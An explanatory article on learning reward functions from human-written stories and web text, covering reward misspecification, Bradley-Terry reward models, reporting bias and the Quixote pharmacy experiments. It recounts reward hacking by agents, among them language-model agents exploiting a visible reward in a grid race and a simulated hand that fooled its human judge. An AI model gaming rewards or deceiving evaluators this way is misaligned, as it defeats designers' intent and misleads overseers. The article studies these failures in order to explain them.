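# Learning reward functions from human-written stories and other text

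## Reward functions and how they are obtained

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes to score higher in future. The rule that produces these scores is the reward function. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, but these tend to leave out things that people care about. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn reward functions instead, including from text such as short accounts of how people go about familiar tasks, children's tales with a moral, and ordinary web pages. Text is appealing because people have already written a great deal about how they behave and what they object to.

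### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state (for a boat in a video game, its position, its speed and whatever is nearby) and takes an action that leads to a new state. Its policy is its way of choosing actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each available action, and training adjusts that network. The reward function gives a number to each state, action or output. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the usual hand-crafted reward for a simulated walking robot, which gives points for staying up and moving forward and deducts points for effort.

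Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Most environments involve chance, so the quantity to maximise is the average return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of one point per step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an agent does better to choose it over a single immediate reward of 50.

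A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network that scores a behaviour or a piece of text. (Yu and colleagues also apply the term to hand-crafted rewards.) Many reward models start out as language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the long first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, with no target for how it should behave. A language model can also be the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the state is then the text so far and the action is the next token.

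### A boat race that nobody finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a well-documented failure of a hand-crafted reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score only by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

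The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 per cent more, on average, than human players.

The fault here was in the reward function, not the learning algorithm. This is called reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward function rewards and what its designers want. Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, in which the agent scores highly in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's circling to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the added rewards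 take a special form in which, roughly, they cancel out over any closed loop. The boat's rewards did not cancel out, because the targets in the lagoon gave a reward again on every lap.

Language models do the same thing in a boat race. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a miniature race on a grid, where the agent earns a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and a hidden score measures real progress around the circuit. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. It rose to about 22, but the hidden score ended near 0 because the models stepped on and off a single arrow tile. A much larger model without this training went round the track properly and had a hidden score of about 48, but its visible reward was only about 24. The visible reward therefore hardly distinguished racing from stepping back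 and forth.

Some of the trouble in these experiments arose because the instructions did not mention laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told one untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, which was still less than half of what the better model scored without that instruction.

### Why a longer list of rules does not fix it

Rewarding the boat for crossing the finishing line and penalizing fires and collisions would probably have fixed its behavior. Patching the reward works less well as a general method, because designers can only patch the problems they think of. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom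 face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These three conditions still don't cover damage to the arm or to anything else on the table.

Reward functions for ordinary errands are even harder to write by hand. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release on work by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, describes a robot sent to a pharmacy for a prescription. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot does best to rob the shop. If the designer adds a penalty for theft, the quickest option becomes pushing to the front of the queue, and after that perhaps shouting at the pharmacist. The designer must also decide how large each penalty should be. If the penalty for pushing in is small, a hurried robot will do it anyway; if it is very large, a robot that sometimes bumps into people by accident may do best to stay at home.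 Çağatan and Zhao regard exhaustive listing as often infeasible because there are too many possible safe actions to enumerate without turning the system into a set of hand-written rules.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms make the problem more pressing, because a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would never have reached. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, and a new objective should not be trusted even after extensive testing.

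Language models can now write and patch reward functions themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines a procedure in which a model writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, each candidate is used to train a policy, and the model revises the code based on the results. Rewards found this way typically far surpass human-written ones on the benchmarks. Two of the researchers watched recordings to check whether the policies also behaved as intended. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards for "walking" and "crawling". In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's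 itch did well on the official reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study is small, with only two raters, both authors. But hopping backwards is clearly not walking, and judging that doesn't require a large panel. The scripted policies also show that the loophole was in the benchmark's reward, regardless of what happened in training.

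### Three sources of a reward

A reward can come from a designer who writes it down, from the choices people make, or from text. The first category includes rewards whose code a language model drafts, since the result is still an explicit formula that a person could have written. Yu and colleagues instead distinguish rewards that humans provide from rewards that come from large pretrained models. Much of their second category belongs under text here, because those models learned most of their information about people from text.

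Choices come in two main forms. One is demonstrations, which show the agent what a person did. The learner then looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. OpenAI suggested this for the boat-racing game, reasoning that nearly all human players would try to finish the course. But as Yu and colleagues note, several rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. Someone who steers a boat round a circuit might want to win, hit targets, or avoid other boats.

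The other form is the preference comparison, a judgement that one of two outputs or behaviours is better. The main argument for this approach is that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. But evaluators can be wrong. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it was grasping the object. Comparisons also take time and money, so some methods try to use fewer of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, starts from a hand-crafted reward and corrects it using people's preferences.

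### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison yields no number, only a winner. The standard way to get from winners to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every option has a reward r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

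If the rewards are equal, the chance that people prefer A to B is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73 per cent. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The assumption also restricts how preferences can combine. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the differences add up to 2, so the model requires them to prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. It cannot fit circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

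Researchers train a reward model by collecting many comparisons and adjusting the network so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. They minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data. The network is commonly a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes removing the part that predicts the next token and attaching one that outputs a single number, the reward for the whole response.

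The formula uses only differences in reward, so only differences can be recovered from comparisons. Adding 100 to both r(A) and r(B) leaves every probability unchanged. Rawat gives the example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. A second pair of rewards, 0.24 and −1.26, has the same gap of 1.5 and so gives the same preference probability, about 82 per cent. Comparisons between the two options therefore can't show which pair is right. At high mileage, the true reward for keeping is 0.2, and the equivalent second set puts it at 0.30. The true rewards rank keeping a low-mileage engine above keeping a high-mileage one, while the second set reverses that ranking, even though both sets fit every comparison within a mileage class equally well. For the same reason, a language model's answer to one question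 may score 7 and its answer to another question 4 without the first being better in any useful sense.

The learned score is open to question even within one comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, cautions that using the model does not imply that human values are literally a single quantity. Labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and honest disagreement about values, and the formula is popular because it gives a simple training objective. A policy that maximises the learned score relentlessly can also over-optimise, so that the score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

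### Text as evidence about what people want

In 2016 OpenAI also suggested fixing the boat's behavior by training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward, because the goal of a typical race is to finish. Text is another possible source of this common sense. People who write about a race almost always mention who finished first, and they rarely praise a competitor for circling instead of finishing.

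Researchers have used quite different kinds of text. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, present Quixote, which builds a reward function from exemplar stories, short stories that show how a familiar task is normally done. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) uses children's stories that teach acceptable behaviour by example. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use raw web documents. They cut a document in two and count its real continuation as preferred to continuations taken from elsewhere. They apply the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences, which works whether or not a person made the choice.

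These methods all use evidence that exists before the agent acts. This saves the labour of having people watch and judge the agent, but a person or a system must then connect the text to the agent's own situation. For example, "She waited her turn" has to be converted into a numerical reward for a particular position in a particular queue.

Reward functions learned from stories are easy to confuse with reward models for writing stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for writing. It compares two continuations of a story on matters such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, explains its reasoning and picks a winner. Its training began with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, and it agreed with human judgements 68 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues used it to train a model to write better fiction. Because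 the reward model assesses the story itself, a gripping tale of a pharmacy robbery could deserve a high score. A robot being trained to collect a prescription would need to learn from the same tale that robbery is a crime.

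## What stories say about human values, and what they leave out

In a 2016 Georgia Tech paper, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who devised the pharmacy example, hypothesized that an AI able to understand stories can learn the values of the culture that produced them, even where nobody has written those values down. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) explained that stories are appealing for this purpose because humanity has no user manual that an engineer could scan into a computer, but every society has stories in which people act on its values.

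The argument for learning reward functions from stories assumes that stories reflect the values of the culture that produced them, and that protagonists tend to act in ways that culture approves of. It also assumes that a learner can tell approved conduct from conduct that a story merely shows, and that what it learns applies to situations no story describes.

### Do stories carry values?

In Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, Riedl said that people who write stories can't help including the values they want to see in good citizens. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Covert War Morality Tales* argues that fiction's main function is to affirm norms. In this view, people use their favourite stories to show whom they regard as heroes and villains, and so reassure their associates that they will behave well themselves.

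There is some evidence for this from folktales. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) define a story's moral as a general lesson about the world that the narrator wishes to impart. They had GPT-4 write a moral for each of 1,760 tales from 54 cultural groups, then grouped the morals by meaning. The largest groups centred on themes such as kindness, courage, deceit and greed. When they grouped the full texts instead, the groups were about kings, daughters and farmers. Tales with quite different characters therefore seem to share lessons. However, this method makes morals easy to find, because a model asked for a moral will supply one whether or not the narrator had any in mind.

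Readers also disagree about what a story's lesson is. In one of the tales that Hobson and colleagues used, four people accused of stealing a camel clear themselves through their powers of observation, and the king makes them his ministers. One reader took the moral to be that intelligence is rewarded, another that rulers must be just. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of Aesop's ant, who refuses to share food with the idle grasshopper. The moral could be that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have plenty should share it. A robot in charge of a food store would withhold food or share it depending on which moral it learned. Some lessons aren't about conduct at all, such as "Fate always finds you," which is how one of Wu and Piper's readers summed up a Korean novel.

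The disagreement has limits. When Wu and Piper showed people pairs of morals and asked which suited a story better, people strongly preferred morals written for that story to those written for a different one. A story seems to narrow the possible lessons without determining a single one, which is enough to support a weaker form of the premise.

Extracting norms from stories has become easier for computers since 2016. *Learning Norms from Stories* says that stories very rarely spell out their norms, and Riedl thought computers would probably need human-level comprehension to extract them. Hobson and colleagues later showed crowd workers a moral written by GPT-4 alongside two written by human readers. For 68 per cent of the texts, most of the workers picked GPT-4's moral as the most applicable. They may have favoured explicitness as much as insight, but the model clearly read well enough to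 compete with human readers.

### Do protagonists behave well?

Riedl and Harrison's Quixote rewards an agent for acting like a story's protagonist rather than like the antagonist or at random. This makes sense if protagonists are mostly decent, as Quillette's *The Universal Structure of Storytelling* (2021) argues. It claims that heroes embody moral virtues much more predictably than physical ones, and that villains are selfish people who threaten to split the community.

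Gulf News' *We need robots to have morals. Could Shakespeare and Austen help?* lists several counterexamples: *Lolita*, John Updike's Rabbit novels and *The Talented Mr Ripley*, whose protagonist is a resourceful killer. Riedl answers in the Science Friday interview that AI picks out the most common signals, and that stories about anti-heroes are a small minority of what a society writes.

Learning from many stories deals with Ripley, who is one murderer among thousands of protagonists, but not with faults that protagonists share. Fictional detectives often search flats without a warrant and action heroes often drive dangerously, so more stories only strengthen that signal. Quillette adds that an interesting protagonist needs room for improvement. If a miser becomes generous in the last chapter, most of his behaviour is what the author set out to criticise, and a learner that copies him throughout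 will practise miserliness far more than generosity.

### Common, depicted and endorsed

A text can provide evidence that an act is common (people often do it), depicted (it happens in the text), or endorsed (the author, judging by the text as a whole, presents it as right). Murder is rare, but crime writers often depict it and seldom endorse it. Driving slightly over the speed limit is common, but hardly any stories praise it.

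Some researchers deliberately treat common behaviour as approved behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. Its method compares the agent's policy with a policy estimated from records of human actions. The agent loses reward for favouring an action that people almost never take, and gains reward for taking an action that people usually take but its own policy neglects. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of a room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. Its basic reward covered only the milk and the number of steps. With the extra reward, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort crying ones on the way.

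But the human records in that experiment were synthetic. Wu and Lin generated them with a random walk programmed to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones 95 per cent of the time. The result shows that an agent can learn a norm that nearly everybody follows, but not whether real records would contain one. The same method would have taught the robot to ignore crying babies if most people in the records had ignored them.

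Stories have an advantage over recordings of behaviour because an author can mark conduct as wrong while describing it. A camera above a pharmacy counter records only that a man pushed into the queue, while a writer can add that the others glared or that he felt ashamed afterwards. Learners could use such reactions as cues, along with the character's eventual fate and the narrator's comments, though all of these can mislead.

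### Thieves, tragedies and Don Quixote

Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* brings up Robin Hood, a criminal who is also the good guy. People who tell the legend generally approve of taking from the rich to give to the poor, which is narrower than approving of theft. A learner that copies protagonists would learn that stealing is acceptable, while one that averages over all stories would learn that stealing is usually wrong but miss the exception. To capture the exception, a learner has to represent why Robin Hood steals, as well as the theft itself.

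In tragedies, a character's fate is a less reliable sign of whether readers approve of what the character did. Macbeth murders his way to the throne and dies for it, so a learner that treats a bad end as a penalty will draw roughly the right conclusion. The same learner will go wrong with Sophocles' Antigone. She also dies, after burying her brother against the king's orders, but many readers think she was right to bury him.

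When a narrator is unreliable, even plain statements of approval are bad evidence. The narrator of *Lolita* abuses a child and eloquently defends himself throughout the book, and Nabokov relies on readers to see through him. Counting favourable and unfavourable sentences would give nearly the opposite of what the book conveys.

The hardest case is the system's namesake, Cervantes's *Don Quixote* (1605), in which a country gentleman reads chivalric romances until he decides to become a knight-errant and do everything he has read about. He knows the code and imitates its heroes faithfully, so he charges at windmills that he takes for giants. Other people suffer greatly for his actions, as Comment's *Have We Out Quixoted Don Quixote* points out. Yet according to an essay on OUPblog, the novel is both a ruthless parody of chivalry and an affirmation of its hero's freedom to make what he likes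 of his life. If that is right, Cervantes endorses something about the man while ridiculing nearly everything he does, and no single label of "good" or "bad" on his actions would capture both judgments.

Andrew Piper of McGill University, who worked on both of the studies of morals above, is now collecting human judgements about conduct in stories. His Zooniverse project, *The Lessons of Stories*, opened to volunteers on 3 November 2026. Each volunteer reads a short card that describes a character's goal in a real story, the choice the character makes in pursuit of it, and the outcome. The volunteer then says whether the character's actions uphold or reject a given value. AI condenses the stories into cards but makes none of the judgements. An earlier project, *Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025), used language models and a questionnaire to assess which moral principles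 characters' behaviour supports.

This is finer-grained than a moral for a whole story, and closer to a reward function, which assigns rewards to particular actions. But it doesn't record whether the author endorses the action. Even if a volunteer correctly marked Antigone's choice as upholding loyalty and the card correctly showed that she failed, a learner would need more information to work out what Sophocles thought of her.

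### Do the lessons carry over?

The usual alternative to stories is demonstrations, but teaching values would take a great many of them. Stories are plentiful, as Harrison said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*. Riedl adds that stories may be more general than demonstrations, which have to take place in the agent's own environment. Stories can also say what characters are thinking, while a demonstration shows only movements. Knowing that a customer waited because others were there first would help a robot in a bakery as much as in a pharmacy.

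Stories contain actions that a robot can't perform, and they skip whatever doesn't matter to the plot. An agent may also copy the behavior in a story without learning the reason for it. In a comment in an online discussion of *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and simply preferred not to steal after emulating its stories. Such a preference may disappear in a different environment. The 2016 paper, as quoted by Vice, acknowledges that extreme circumstances could still bring out "psychotic-appearing behavior".

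In reply, Riedl told Georgia Tech that the technique suits robots with a limited purpose, and called it a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning. The experiment couldn't have shown more than that, since its stories were written for it and were all about going to the pharmacy. The 2016 work offered less evidence for this premise than for the other three.

### What everyone already knows

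Even a perfect reader can learn only from what people write down. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes.

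Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, following what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as necessary and no more. For example, they wouldn't usually say that someone who paid for a book then owned it. Writers also choose events that will interest people, usually ones that are unusual or involve conflict. Riedl remarks that any story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. He illustrates both habits with a news report of a bank robbery. The report describes what made that robbery different from others, so a system could read many such reports and never learn what ordinary robberies have in common.

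Writers are most likely to leave out the conduct that a robot in a pharmacy most needs to learn, such as waiting and paying. If the robot estimated normal behaviour by counting events in stories, it would overestimate how often customers argue, faint or pull out a gun.

A learner can also use these omissions by looking for expectations that failed, as Gordon and Van Durme suggest. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. By the same reasoning, people mention lateness because they expect punctuality, so the lopsided count is fairly good evidence of what people expect of others, though poor evidence of how often people are late. Riedl similarly argues that readers can infer the normal course of events from stories about unexpected obstacles. But people don't always approve of the conduct they expect. If a traveller writes with surprise that a border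 guard didn't ask for a bribe, readers learn that guards there usually do, but not that anyone approves.

Writers also mention what they care about, even when it is unsurprising. Gordon and Van Durme note that reports of forest fires give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but rarely the number of chipmunks affected. A learner that treated this attention as evidence of value could also learn that chipmunks don't matter much, which reflects the reporters' values but may be wrong.

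Larger models overcome some of this. "Green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that the largest language models of the time were starting to get typical colours right. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also reports that models overcome the bias to some extent, though they still reflect biases in their training text. But for models trained on captioned images, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that more data and bigger models did not by themselves produce skills such as counting or judging positions, because people rarely put such details in captions. Asking annotators for these details worked better. For the same images, some instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of numbers and positions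 as others.

None of these tests concerns values, but Riedl proposed the same remedy as in the last one, which is to pay people online to write typical stories about a given situation, at whatever level of detail the learner needs. The writers then include the dull parts because they are asked to.

### Whose values

Even a learner that could perfectly identify what a text endorses would still learn the values of whoever wrote it. A Victorian novelist may present a wife's obedience as a virtue, with a happy ending and an approving narrator, and the learner would conclude that wives should obey. Vice makes the same complaint about the Bible, whose values don't all fit the present.

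Riedl nevertheless opposes selecting the stories. He told Vice that a curator in effect claims to know better than all of society what is right. He said everything available from a culture should be included, because more examples make its average behaviour easier to find. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, whom Vice also interviewed, saw no way to avoid filtering and called the choice of stories a political question.

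Moreno's point seems stronger, because other people filter the stories before engineers collect them. Many people in the past could not write, publishers rejected most of those who could, and only some of the surviving books have been translated or scanned. An average over the available texts gives a prolific author more weight than a village with an oral tradition. The folktales that Hobson and colleagues used came from every inhabited continent, but most were European and all were in English translation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on mainly English text can skew models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the skew may persist in multilingual settings.

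Wu and Piper studied how much cultures differ in what they take from the same story. They took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected three morals per version, 588 in total. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical meaning. Morals written in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, readers slightly preferred morals by people from their own region. With one short summary per country and three readers per version, the study could easily have missed larger differences, particularly over whole books.

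Nearly all the language models that Wu and Piper tested wrote morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models' morals also favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones such as power and hedonism. Wu and Piper note that earlier surveys found that cultures differ mainly in how much they endorse the less popular values. This is a problem for Riedl's plan to look for the average, because averaging tends to remove the values on which cultures differ most. People still preferred the models' morals to human ones, so asking readers which moral they like best would not reveal that these values were under-represented.

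### Four kinds of text

Didactic stories show most clearly which behavior people approve of. The tale of George Washington admitting he cut down a cherry tree is told to teach honesty. In the American comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, which researchers later used to train a classifier, Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. A commenter in the online discussion of Riedl and Harrison's paper suggested starting a machine on tales like these and adding morally complicated ones later, as parents do with children. But such stories are short and cover a limited range of situations, mostly from childhood. They also tend to present one generation's opinion as settled fact.

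People write exemplar stories on request, and nobody in the story praises the customer for paying. The learner treats paying as right because the researchers asked for normal behaviour and chose an errand that people normally carry out decently. With a different subject, the stories may no longer support treating normal behaviour as right. Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery, which show how robberies usually go but not whether anyone should commit one.

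Fiction covers far more of life than stories written on request, including dilemmas no one would think to ask for, and it gives characters' reasons. Writers show approval indirectly, through tone, consequences and other characters' reactions, and sometimes they deliberately leave the reader unsure.

General text, such as news, manuals, reviews and forum posts, is by far the most plentiful source and the most uneven. A furious complaint about a queue-jumper shows disapproval more plainly than most novels do, but another writer may boast about jumping the queue. A crime report may describe a theft without comment because the reporter assumes readers already know it was wrong.

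## Rewarding an agent for following the course of a story

A robot that collects prescriptions needs a reward function that gives queueing and paying a higher reward than robbing the pharmacy. Riedl and Harrison's Quixote builds such a function from example stories, giving the agent a bonus each time it carries out the next event in the usual course of the errand. Quixote learns that course with methods from Scheherazade, an earlier Georgia Tech program that uses many people's stories to infer how a familiar situation normally unfolds.

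### How Scheherazade builds a plot graph

*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) describes Scheherazade, a system designed to produce interactive fiction, in which a player decides what a character does next. Writers of such games normally work out by hand which events can follow which. Scheherazade learns this from stories and stores it as a plot graph, a map of which events in a type of story must come before others and which exclude each other.

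The stories come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a doctoral thesis on the system, Li describes giving each worker a short description of a situation, such as a date at a cinema, and names for the characters. The worker then wrote 10 to 20 sentences covering the whole sequence of events. Li paid 60 cents to a dollar per story and found that 60 to 80 stories were enough for a graph of 40 to 50 events, so a graph cost roughly $36 to $80. Workers had to use one verb per sentence and avoid pronouns and conditionals because computers still read free text badly.

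The program starts by grouping sentences that describe the same event, such as "John walked into the bank" and "John entered the bank". It compares the words that play the same grammatical role in each sentence, and how far into its story each sentence comes. It discards sentences that resemble too few others, typically 20 to 40 per cent of them. For stories about a pharmacy, only about 70 per cent of sentences ended up in a group made up mainly of sentences about the same event. Li suggested paying more workers to remove misplaced sentences, which raised the figure to about 90 per cent in a preliminary trial on bank robbery stories.

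Next, the program counts the stories that contain each pair of events and checks which event came first. Its confidence in an ordering is roughly the chance that a fair coin, tossed once per story, would give fewer heads than the number of stories in which the events occur in that order. Suppose ten stories mention both entering the bank and approaching the teller. If entering comes first in eight of them, the confidence is about 0.94, but if it comes first in only six, the confidence is about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, which Li found to work well, the program would accept the ordering in the first case and leave the events unordered in the second. It then restores some rejected orderings where two events are much further apart in the stories than on the graph.

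The program finds mutually exclusive events by measuring how well the presence of one event predicts the absence of another. The measure is mutual information:

MI(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of A happening or not and B happening or not, and each p is the share of stories in which that combination or event occurs. In a set of 60 robbery stories, for example, the robber might hand over a note in 20 and pull out a gun in 20. If the two events were unrelated, about seven stories would contain both. If no story contains both, the mutual information is about 0.17 (using natural logarithms). This is well above Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, so the program would treat the note and the gun as alternatives.

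Some pairs of events rarely appear in the same story, but when they do, one usually comes before the other. If the earlier event were compulsory, the later one could never happen, so the program marks the earlier event as optional. In the bank robbery graph, for instance, the teller's greeting to the robber is optional.

Li and colleagues built a graph of 31 events from 60 stories about a bank robbery, after correcting the sentence groups by hand. The graph allows at least 149,148 sequences of events. According to *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), stories generated this way were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people.

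The orderings were less reliable. Li had 144 workers judge pairs of events from the graph for a cinema date. They agreed with the graph about 70 per cent of the time when it placed one event directly before another, but only about 30 per cent of the time when it left two events unordered, though they often disagreed among themselves about the unordered pairs too. A missing ordering in a game produces an odd scene, such as a robber handing over his bag before he shows his gun, while in a reward function it gives the agent full reward for doing things in the wrong order.

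### How Quixote turns the graph into rewards

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, convert the plot graph into a trajectory tree, which contains every sequence of events that the graph permits. The root is the start of the story. It has a branch for each event that could come first, each of those events has a branch for each event that could come next, and so on until the story ends. The same event can appear in many places. For example, withdrawing money before seeing a doctor and withdrawing it afterwards are separate points in the tree.

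The agent's state includes its place in the tree, because its position in a room doesn't show whether it has already paid. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the state must include this history.

When the agent does something that matches one of the next events in the tree, it earns a bonus and moves to that event. Harrison and Riedl multiply a base bonus by the share of stories in which the event occurs. With a base of 10, the agent earns 10 points for an event that occurs in every story and 5 for one that occurs in half of them. It loses a point for any other step.

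The agent then learns by trial and error. Harrison and Riedl used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each action, their agent moves its estimate for that action halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and its highest estimate for the state it has reached. At first it acts at random 80 per cent of the time, and this share falls slowly over 200,000 attempts at the errand.

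Quixote uses the stories to define a range of acceptable behaviour, and the agent can choose whichever acceptable course of action earns the most reward in its own environment. Quixote doesn't try to make the agent reproduce every story, unlike methods that look for a reward to explain people's demonstrations. The agent has to work out for itself what the stories skip, such as how to get from the bank to the pharmacy.

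### How large the bonus has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how the bonuses change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for getting the medicine and loses 1 for each step. A thief enters the pharmacy, takes the medicine and goes home, which is three steps and a total of 7 points. An honest customer enters, joins the queue, asks for the medicine, pays, takes it and goes home, which is six steps and a total of 4 points. Without the bonuses, the agent therefore steals.

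Now add a bonus r for each event in the story, where the events are entering, queueing, asking and paying. The honest customer earns all four bonuses and the thief earns only the one for entering:

honest total = 4 + 4r
thief's total = 7 + r

The honest total is larger when 3r > 3, or r > 1. With r = 2, the agent earns 12 by being honest and 9 by stealing.

However, the agent might do even better by paying repeatedly. If every payment earned the bonus, each extra one would lose a point and gain 2, so ten more would raise the honest total from 12 to 22. With no limit on the number of steps, the agent would never go home. Repeating a payment raises the total whenever r exceeds 1. In this example, honesty beats theft under the same condition, so any r that encourages honesty also encourages endless payment.

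The trajectory tree removes this problem. Once the agent has paid, it is at a new point in the tree, where paying again earns nothing and wastes a step. Harrison and colleagues give this as a main reason for tracking progress, because stories often include events that an agent could repeat, such as entering and leaving buildings.

### The pharmacy experiments

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in Pharmacy World, a small grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring home either strong or weak medicine, preferably strong. Both require money, and strong medicine also requires a prescription. To get a prescription, the agent must have an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs, which takes fewer steps than asking for it.

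For the pharmacy experiments, Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph of 13 events by hand and generated 213 stories from it, which gave a tree with 827 points. They also decided by hand which action in Pharmacy World matched each event. The experiments therefore tested whether rewards based on a good plot graph produce good behaviour, but not whether a computer could get such a graph from people's writing. They didn't involve reading any stories, although Georgia Tech's press release described Quixote as training robots to read them.

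The trained agent always behaved acceptably. It went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong medicine and went home. If the clinic examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after going to the bank. If both failed, which should happen about 6 per cent of the time, it bought the weak medicine.

Harrison and colleagues then asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent behaved more like a human. The participants made 108 comparisons between Quixote and an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home. They chose Quixote in 74, the other agent in 20, and neither in 14.

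In another 91 comparisons, people judged Quixote against an agent programmed to copy what most of three human players had done. They preferred the copy by 42 to 14, with 35 ties. The main difference was that after a failed examination, the human players tried again for a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote went to the bank first because it was on the way. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 responses still named one of them as more humanlike, which suggests a fair amount of noise in the judgements. The preference for Quixote over the simpler agent is too large to be explained by noise, but people were asked which agent seemed more human, and behaviour can seem less human without being bad, such as visiting the bank between two doctors.

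### When the stories don't match the world

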